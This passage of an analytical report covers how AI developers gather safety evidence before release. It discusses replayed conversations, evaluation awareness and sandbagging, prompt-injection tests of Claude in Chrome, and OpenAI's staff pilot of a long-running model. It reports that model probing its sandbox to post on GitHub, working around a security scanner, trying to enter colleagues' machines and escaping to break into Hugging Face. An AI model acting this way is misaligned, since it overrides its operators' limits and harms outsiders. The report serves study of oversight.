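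Rare failures are much harder to find. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million, so the developer should expect a clean result whether or not the model has the fault. If the failure does occur, the auditor still has to notice it. The team assumed that its auditor would always recognise a new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, checking 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000. Ruling out a one-in-ten-million failure by the same standard would take about 200 million conversations. The 3/n rule gives a figure of 30 million, but that would be enough only if the auditor could recognise the failure from a single case.

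OpenAI says the rarest behavior its experiments can practically measure is one that occurs once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses red-teaming for anything rarer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes AI auditors that repeatedly alter a task to provoke a failure. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. This kind of search can reveal a rare failure but not how often it will happen.

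The counts also depend on the grader, which reads the model's written reasoning to judge, for example, whether the model knew that a statement was false. If later models reveal less in their written reasoning, the grader will miss more misbehaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), that many of the properties overseers rely on to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

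### Why replayed conversations look less like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can make the model look less dangerous. The model may hide abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may appear more cooperative than it is.

Replayed conversations should look less like tests to a model, because real people wrote the messages for their own purposes. OpenAI's researchers checked this by giving GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asking it to label each as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. The model usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations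 it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A second check measured metagaming, OpenAI's term for when a model reasons about how somebody will grade or oversee its work. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations but in 62% to 76% of conventional tests of misbehaviour. The rate in replayed conversations was close to the rate in real ones.

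In these checks GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. A new model has to continue an older model's conversations and might detect the difference in style. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 suggest that this isn't a serious problem so far. The model's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 of every 100,000 in real use.

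A low rate of suspicion can also mean that a simulation is unrealistic. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* observes that models grow suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. Both happen in real use, so a model may be less suspicious in a simulation that leaves them out than it would be in real use.

When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 5.1%, which is how often GPT-5.2 called a replayed chat a test when asked. The closer comparison is with the metagaming rate of 62% to 76% in conventional tests. The AISI result is a strong reason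 to want more lifelike tests than the conventional ones, but it doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 would take a replayed conversation for a real one.

Knowing that a model is aware of being tested isn't enough to tell how far a test result is off, or in which direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings. They compared a purpose-built test with roughly similar cases from real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones, yet they behaved 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. This may be partly because they misjudged what the test was for. A model passed 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought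 the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

A developer therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that the model behaved better in the test than it would in deployment. On LessWrong, cheema (2026) makes a related complaint about Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In Anthropic's audit, awareness of a test appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

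### Coding agents and pretend tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the model only has to write text. A coding agent also runs programs, edits files and contacts other computers, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The developer can rarely rebuild all of those systems as they were during the original task, and can't let an unreleased model act on the live ones because it could cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict.

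OpenAI's solution was to have a second language model simulate the tools. The researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5. When the agent issued a command, the second model invented a plausible response. The researchers gave this second model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

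OpenAI tested the realism of the simulation by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the material, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour also roughly matched those in real use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The realism checks are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than the chat study's comparison of forecasts for a new model with its behaviour after release.

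By December OpenAI was more cautious about simulated tools, warning in its account of how it measures alignment that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a session is artificial, even when the task came from a real user. Stronger models are better at detecting these inconsistencies, so a simulation that passed as real with GPT-5.4 may not with its successors. The developer therefore has to repeat the realism test with each new model.

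### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside auditors can't normally use this method, because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had received free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's private traffic.

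The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to detect a modest change between two versions. In the main study's direct comparison, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Auditors also usually cannot see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for dishonest behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

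WildChat worked badly for six behaviours related to tools and longer tasks, such as misreporting tool results. Errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a greeting.

Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had also scored, their ranking agreed with Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the check doesn't rule out that bias.

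### The need for an earlier deployment

The WildChat results suggest that the age of the replayed conversations matters less than whether people were using the system for the same kind of task. Using conversations two or three years out of date made forecasts for ordinary chat only somewhat worse, but they were of little use for forecasting work with tools, which WildChat hardly contains.

Replaying old conversations is much better suited to testing a successor than a first-of-a-kind system. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 in the same product, where largely similar users asked it similar questions. A company about to release its first agent that can spend a customer's money has no past conversations in which customers trusted an agent with money. It could replay ordinary chats, but they would contain few of the situations in which the new agent could do harm. The researchers warn against treating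 their results as evidence about models with substantially new capabilities.

Users may also change their behaviour in response to a new model. Each replay ends after one reply, so a simulation, like a silent trial, misses these reactions. OpenAI found in early experiments that simulating several turns barely improved its estimates. However, it was estimating how often replies are bad, and the drawbacks of a new safeguard depend partly on how people respond to it.

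Over months, as people learn what a model can do, they may also give it harder tasks and check its work less. The team measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour one to three weeks after release, too early to capture these changes.

A developer with no suitable conversations can collect some by first releasing the system to a small group in a pilot, then replay them with each later version. The version those first users get has not been tested this way, so they have to be protected by limits on what the system can do and by people watching closely enough to stop it.

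## Claude in the browser: a year from 1,000 users to general release

On 26 August 2025 Anthropic started a pilot that gave 1,000 subscribers a Chrome extension, now called Claude in Chrome. The extension lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in accounts where the user is already logged in. The company widened access in steps and announced general release in August 2026. Most of the safety evidence it published during the rollout concerns prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in material that an agent reads.

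### How prompt injection works in a browser

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a test in which Claude was working through a user's inbox. One email that looked like a notice from the user's employer said that messages should be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails. It had received the user's request and the contents of the inbox as one stream of text, and language models don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from other text that looks like instructions. After Anthropic added defences, Claude recognised the same email as probable phishing and didn't delete anything.

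The user may be unable to spot such an attack, because the instructions can be in white text on a white background, in a hidden form field, or in the title of a browser tab.

At launch, the main protection was user control. Users chose which sites Claude could work on, and Claude asked them before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also barred Claude from some kinds of site, including financial services, and gave it standing instructions on handling sensitive data. Classifiers to detect suspicious instructions were still at an early stage.

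*Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two automatic checks that Anthropic added later. Probes screen web content before Claude acts on it. If a probe detects a likely attack, the system warns Claude to be suspicious, and Claude can check with the user. A separate classifier examines each action Claude is about to take, such as opening a new site or typing into a page, and blocks it if it doesn't match what the user asked for. In the mailbox example, the probe could catch the email, and the classifier could catch the deletion, which the user never requested. Because the two checks examine different things, the same attack is less likely to get past both than it would be with two filters that read the same text.

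### The figures at launch

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. All the tests used an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asks for confirmation much less often, so neither figure includes the protection a user provides by refusing a request.

The value of that protection depends on the user. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the programmer Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about this kind of risk. The rate applies only to attacks, and most web pages contain none. But hostile emails cost almost nothing to send, and at 11.2%, an attacker who reached all 1,000 pilot users in autonomous mode could expect about 112 successes.

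Anthropic also reported a fall from 35.7% to 0% on a "challenge" set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as the hidden form fields. This result is weaker than it looks, because the company had designed some of its safeguards with these attacks in mind and didn't give the number of cases. Five successes in 14 attempts would give a rate of 35.7%. If the set was that small, no successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

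Anthropic said it involved real users because its own testers couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice, and because attackers keep inventing new methods. It wanted to use examples from the pilot to train its classifiers and models, and to design better permission controls. It asked for volunteers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers weren't used for anything safety-critical or sensitive. It advised them to start with trusted sites and avoid using Claude on financial, legal and medical ones.

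The company's plan for expansion was much vaguer. It wanted to bring the attack rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it did not announce how low they had to be for the next step or what event would stop the pilot.

### Expansion and the November test

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), the company expanded access to 10,000 users on 16 September and admitted everyone still on the waiting list on 29 September. It opened access to all subscribers to Max, the plan from which it had drawn its pilot users, on 24 November, and to subscribers to every other paid plan on 18 December. The notes for the two September expansions list new features but no safety results.

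Claude also gained more freedom at each step. In September it began handling longer tasks while the user worked in another tab, and then working across several tabs at once. In November Anthropic added scheduled tasks and an option to approve a plan and let Claude carry it out without asking again. A first month with few problems among 1,000 users would have been weak evidence about later months, because both the number of users and the product had changed.

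With the November expansion, Anthropic published results from a new test. An automated attacker combined and adapted techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 13.8% of the attacks that Claude Sonnet 4 encountered succeeded. The rate was 10.7% with the launch safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones. For the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the three rates were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%.

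The launch safeguards had halved the attack success rate in August. Against the adaptive attacker, they cut it by less than a quarter for Sonnet 4, and for Opus 4.5 the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The improved safeguards did far better, but Anthropic warned that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can often succeed over many, and an attacker on the web can easily make a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which used very strong attacks and wasn't limited to browsers. Attackers got through to Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for a hundred would have been about 99%, so some targets evidently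 resisted every attempt.

### The figures at general release

By August 2026 Anthropic's initial evaluation, which it had developed around the time of the pilot's launch, no longer distinguished between its newest models. No attack in it succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the probes and the action check. Anthropic retired it and moved to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The results the company has published since the launch come from three different tests:

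| Test | Model and safeguards | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 cases | Launch version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: adaptive attacker | Opus 4.5, November safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026: red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5, November safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026: red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5, current safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

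The attacks and the way of judging them both changed, so the last column does not show a fall from 11.2% to zero. The grader from November was no longer available, so Anthropic used a more capable one and checked successful attacks by hand, which reduces the number of attacks wrongly counted as successes. It also let the models reason before acting, which they had not done in the November test.

The two results for Opus 4.5 are the most worrying in the table. In November, the safeguards of the time seemed to stop more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but against the red-teamers' attacks they stopped about one in twenty. The launch safeguards had declined similarly when tested against the adaptive attacker. Because safeguards have twice done well on one test and badly on the next, the current result of zero could also fail to hold on the next test.

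The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 in the final test is much fairer, because both faced attacks from the same evaluation and were graded the same way. The drop from 16.7% to zero is a large improvement, but some of it may come from familiarity with the attacks. Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards, and it didn't make clear in its announcement whether it kept this test's attacks out of the library.

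A score of zero also doesn't rule out successful attacks. If the retired evaluation still consisted of the original 123 cases, which Anthropic doesn't specify, the 3/n rule would allow a true attack success rate of up to about 2.4%. The cases came from only 29 scenarios, and if variations on a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to 10%. For the newer test, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a figure of 129 browser scenarios, and no attack succeeded in any of them against Opus 5 with both checks on. By the same rule, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic probably made many attempts in each scenario, but repeated attempts reveal little about scenarios that the testers left out.

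With both checks on, 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic rated low in severity. 9to5Mac reports that Anthropic warned the safeguards reduce the risk but can't eliminate it.

### What the pilot contributed

Anthropic could have run the tests behind every rate in the table without any users. The pilot's contribution is hard to identify. Anthropic lists real-world monitoring, automated attackers and outside red-teamers as sources of the attacks in its training library, but it doesn't say what share came from monitoring, so pilot users may have supplied some of the most useful examples or hardly any.

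Anthropic does not appear to have published how many attacks pilot users encountered or how many succeeded. When it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it referred readers to its post on prompt injection for lessons from the pilot. That post contains the results against the automated attacker and a description of the defences, but no data on users.

Even a report of zero incidents from the first weeks would have been weak evidence of safety. Suppose that one browsing task in 100,000 runs into a real attack, and that each of the 1,000 users gave Claude ten tasks a day for the three weeks before the first expansion. Together they would have encountered about two attacks. If each attack had an 11.2% chance of success, the chance that none succeeded would have been roughly 80%. The true frequency of attacks is unknown, but attackers also had little reason to write attacks for so small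 an audience, and they have much more reason now. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reported that the Chrome Web Store listed more than 3 million users while the product was still in beta.

Starting small limited the damage that a system with known weaknesses could do, which is a good reason to run a pilot even if it produces no data. But the pilot stayed at 1,000 users for only three weeks, and Anthropic had admitted everyone on the waiting list within five weeks.

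The pilot was much better suited to showing how people behave when Claude asks for permission. Some users will read each request, and others will approve everything to get past the prompts. Automated attacks can't measure this behavior, and Willison's objection depends on it. Anthropic must have learned something about it, because it changed the permission system repeatedly. At general release it made automatic approval the default. The action check now approves most steps, though users can switch back to approving them by hand. Claude still asks before making purchases or sharing personal data. The announcement doesn't report how often pilot users approved or refused requests, so outsiders can't judge whether the action check is more careful than the users it replaced.

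Outside security researchers found serious faults that the published attack rates don't cover. On 26 December 2025, eight days after the extension reached every paid plan, they reported a flaw called ShadowPrompt, according to BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patches ShadowPrompt vulnerability in Claude Chrome Extension*. The extension trusted messages from any web address within claude.ai, and an attacker could combine this with a second flaw to send Claude commands. The victim only had to visit a web page, The Hacker News (2026) reported, citing the work of Oren Yomtov at Koi Security. Anthropic has since fixed the problem.

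The security firm LayerX found another flaw, ClaudeBleed, which let any other extension in the same browser give Claude commands (SecurityWeek, *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover*). Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) dates the first report to May 2026, about three months before general release.

In both cases the attacker's words reached Claude as if the user had typed them. Probes that screen web content don't cover text that arrives this way, and comparing Claude's actions with the user's request is of little help if the attacker wrote the request. These were vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated, not recorded attacks on users. But they mean that an attacker could take over the browser even if hidden instructions in web pages had a success rate of zero. A pilot with friendly volunteers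 was unlikely to expose either flaw, whereas a security review of the extension's code could have found both before anyone installed it.

### How the pilot compares with Article 60 of the EU AI Act

Anthropic set the terms of its own pilot. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act now sets formal conditions for some trials of this sort. It covers testing in "real world conditions" before a system goes on the market.

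The article did not govern this pilot. It has applied only since 2 August 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing provision* records, and it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It originally covered only those listed in the Act's Annex III, whose areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the article to high-risk systems under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices. For products under Section B, which include aircraft, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A general browser assistant doesn't fall into these groups just because it can fill in forms, although a version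 sold for screening job applicants probably would.

The conditions are still a useful standard for comparison. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* reproduces them in full.

| | Article 60 | Claude in Chrome pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A national authority approves the test plan; 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out | Anthropic decided |
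| Duration | Six months, with a possible extension of six more | No announced limit; three months as a research preview, then about nine in beta |
| Consent | Informed consent, which participants can withdraw at any time | Users joined a waiting list and installed the extension after published warnings |
| Undoing harm | People must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions | Confirmations before high-risk actions |
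| Serious incidents | The developer reports them, and must fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test | No published rule |
| Outcome | The developer notifies the authority of the final results | Published attack rates, without data on users |

The pilot comes fairly close to Article 60's standard on consent. Its users volunteered, and Anthropic told them plainly what could go wrong. However, their inboxes also contained messages from people who had not consented. Article 60 wouldn't necessarily protect those senders, because it requires consent only from the subjects of the test.

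The condition on reversing decisions would be the hardest for a browser agent to meet. It suits a system that scores job applications, because an employer can ignore the score. A browser agent acts directly, and nobody can recall a confidential email once it reaches an attacker. Under a strict reading, the developer might have to hold back every irreversible action until a person approved it, which would rule out much of the autonomy Anthropic added during the year.

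Article 60 doesn't set a numerical threshold for stopping a trial either, though the European Commission is to specify what a test plan must include. The article's main advantage over Anthropic's arrangement is that a regulator sees the plan beforehand, can inspect the trial without warning and is told of serious incidents. The developer doesn't have to publish those incident reports, so if the same rules had applied to the pilot, the public might have learned no more than it did.

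## A long-running model tried by OpenAI's own staff

The first users of Claude in Chrome were paying customers. A developer can begin with a narrower group, its own employees, and Fortune (2025) gives this as an example of how a staged deployment might start. In spring 2026 OpenAI ran a pilot among its staff with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model acted outside its limits in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gave the first public account on 20 July.

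### What the model did

The same model had made news in May by disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI described two of the model's failures in detail.

In the first, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, should have kept it from reaching GitHub, but the model looked for a weakness for about an hour, found one and published its result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

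This resembles prompt injection, because the model let text it had read override its instructions, although nobody had planted the text to mislead it. The consequences were minor, but OpenAI couldn't undo them. It quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and OpenAI lists six later record-setting entries that cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

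In the second case, while solving a problem, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions. It tried to retrieve them from the computers running the evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then worked around the scanner. It was open about this in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning, so anyone reading the record could recognise what it was doing, but a model that reasoned less openly would have been harder to catch.

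### Why tests for short tasks missed it

Older models usually stopped at a barrier and went back to the user, so testers could end a test there and miss little. With a persistent model, the behaviour that matters may start only after the model reaches the barrier. A 20-minute version of the speedrun would have ended with the model still inside the sandbox, and the tester would probably have counted that as a pass.

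Longer sessions also give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose it oversteps its limits once in every 1,000 steps. A test of 20 steps has a 2% chance of showing this, while a working session of 2,000 steps has an 86% chance. The calculation treats the steps as independent, which probably understates the risk from a persistent model, since it can learn from each failed attempt.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions in long sessions, which a short test can't reveal.

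Many of the controls had a similar weakness because they judge one action at a time, blocking it or asking the user to approve it. In the second case, each step could look acceptable by itself while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Filters that judge single messages have the same problem.

### The repair and the replay

OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had observed, and reports that better results on them coincided with safer behaviour in later use. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users also got better ways to review what the model had done in a long session.

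As with Claude in Chrome, some users may approve without reading, especially after several false alarms. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

Before restoring access, the company put the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. They caught considerably more of its misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, and gave examples:

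- The model started a second coding session with looser settings than the job needed.
- It noticed that a resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, went exploring other machines under its user's account. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to get into machines belonging to other employees.
- It issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran.

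The low rating is easy to accept for the first example. It is less convincing for the other two, because a monitor is supposed to catch harmful attempts even if they fail. The harm in those two cases was small partly because the attempt on colleagues' machines failed and the command never ran.

OpenAI didn't report how many situations it replayed or what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught. It acknowledges in a footnote that the model might not repeat the same misaligned action, because its behaviour varies and the reconstruction was imperfect. If the action doesn't recur, the training might have worked, or the model might just have happened to take another route. Repeating each situation many times would help to tell which. But even if the safeguards stopped every serious attempt in 20 independent replays, they could still miss up to about 15% of such attempts, according to the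 3/n rule.

OpenAI later used a different kind of replay on the July 2026 incident, in which its models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the recorded break-in. The recording definitely contained misbehaviour for the monitor to find. But it can't show what the agents would have tried next if somebody had intervened, and OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring. A live case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three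 minutes later.

The internal pilot exposed a kind of failure that OpenAI had no test for. Replay then let the company check its fix without waiting for the failure to happen again, which could have taken a long time.

By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It didn't give the number of users or sessions, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

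### Whether better evaluations could have found it first

To some extent they probably could have. OpenAI presents both cases as lessons from internal use, but the speedrun was an internal evaluation of research skill rather than safety. The second case involved private submissions and evaluation computers, so it also looks much more like a benchmark than an employee's ordinary work. The model needed a long, difficult task with the easiest route blocked, and a developer can set that up deliberately.

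OpenAI's AI auditors now do something similar. They have found models trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, which is close to what happened in the spring. This makes it more plausible that a determined search would have found the problem before the pilot did. However, the auditors' designers already knew about the earlier failures, and in December OpenAI was still working to extend its fixed evaluations to longer interactions.

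A test that runs for days costs far more than a single question, so the developer can afford fewer such tests. Real work also presents obstacles that no test designer planned for.

OpenAI points out that internal use reflects how its own researchers work, so the findings may not apply elsewhere. For example, few of those researchers are likely to ask a model to run a payroll or manage patients' appointments. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the company from learning what the model would have done next.

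OpenAI could therefore have foreseen the general problem of a persistent model pushing against its limits, and tested for it. It is much less likely that anyone would have predicted the particular conflict between the contest's instructions and the company's.

### Three stages with a safety review between them

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) makes internal deployment a formal stage in a model's life, between research and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment it becomes available more broadly. A model must go through a safety review before it advances, and OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model at each stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the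 OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI relies on different protections at different stages of a model's development. During research, it is least certain of the model's alignment (how far the model does what people intend), so it depends mostly on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape containment.

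Containment has to be looser in internal deployment for the model to be of much use. Employees can give it access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. It watches particularly for attempts to bypass restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

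Under these rules the speedrun would presumably count as research, and the model would have had no live connection to GitHub. That is a real improvement, but such a barrier can also fail. The model that got out in September did so because the network was misconfigured.

The step from research to internal deployment seems the hardest to judge, because reviewers have to predict how the model will behave with real access, using evidence mostly from settings where it had very little. This is a good reason to divide the internal stage further, starting with a few employees and few permissions. OpenAI wants such decisions to rest on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls them "an aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation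 or nuclear power will be difficult.

### Harm outside the company

A pilot limited to employees can still harm people outside the company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Fortune in 2025 that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. The 2026 incidents strengthen this objection, because the contestants on GitHub and the staff of Hugging Face had not joined any trial. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models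 become more capable.

Employees may also have versions more dangerous than anything the public gets. Researchers often use models without the usual refusal training, and a malicious insider or a thief could misuse them. Internal models also increasingly write the code for their successors. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. A model that altered experiments or hid inconvenient results in that work could do lasting, hard-to-notice damage.

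Outsiders have little chance of seeing any of this as it happens, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said there is "no way to know from the outside." Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it occurred, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematics without mentioning the problem. When Transformer was writing in July, only California had a state law on the subject in force. It requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, but the reports go privately to a state office and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices they describe.

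To OpenAI's credit, it withdrew a model that its staff valued although nobody had required it to. But a voluntary pause protects outsiders only as long as the company keeps choosing to pause. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

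### Embedded outside assessors

One reply to the problem of secrecy is to let outsiders work inside the company, since with enough access they can reach important conclusions, including unwelcome ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already done something similar in February and March 2026, when it ran a pilot assessment of agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, for which METR had access to internal models and unpublished information. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the conclusion that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

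On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward |
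| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to internal deployment. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months, and one of the claims they will test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. According to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

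Transluce could help determine whether OpenAI's evaluations are likely to miss failures like those in the spring. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week visit, starting in early December 2026, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings. The public will receive the findings on released models, but the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models.

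Critics object that this is much less than the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve team members and choose which staff they speak to. In an NPR report reposted as Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's Slack. She also values interviews with employees because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

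Time may be as serious a limit as access. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo has four months, which should give its researchers time to read far more of the record themselves.

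If assessors had been in place in the spring, they might well have learned of the GitHub incident weeks before the public did. Transluce's terms would have allowed them to tell the board committee, but not to publish their findings about the model while it remained internal.

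## Emergency cooling for reactors: a small test, computer models and a late large one

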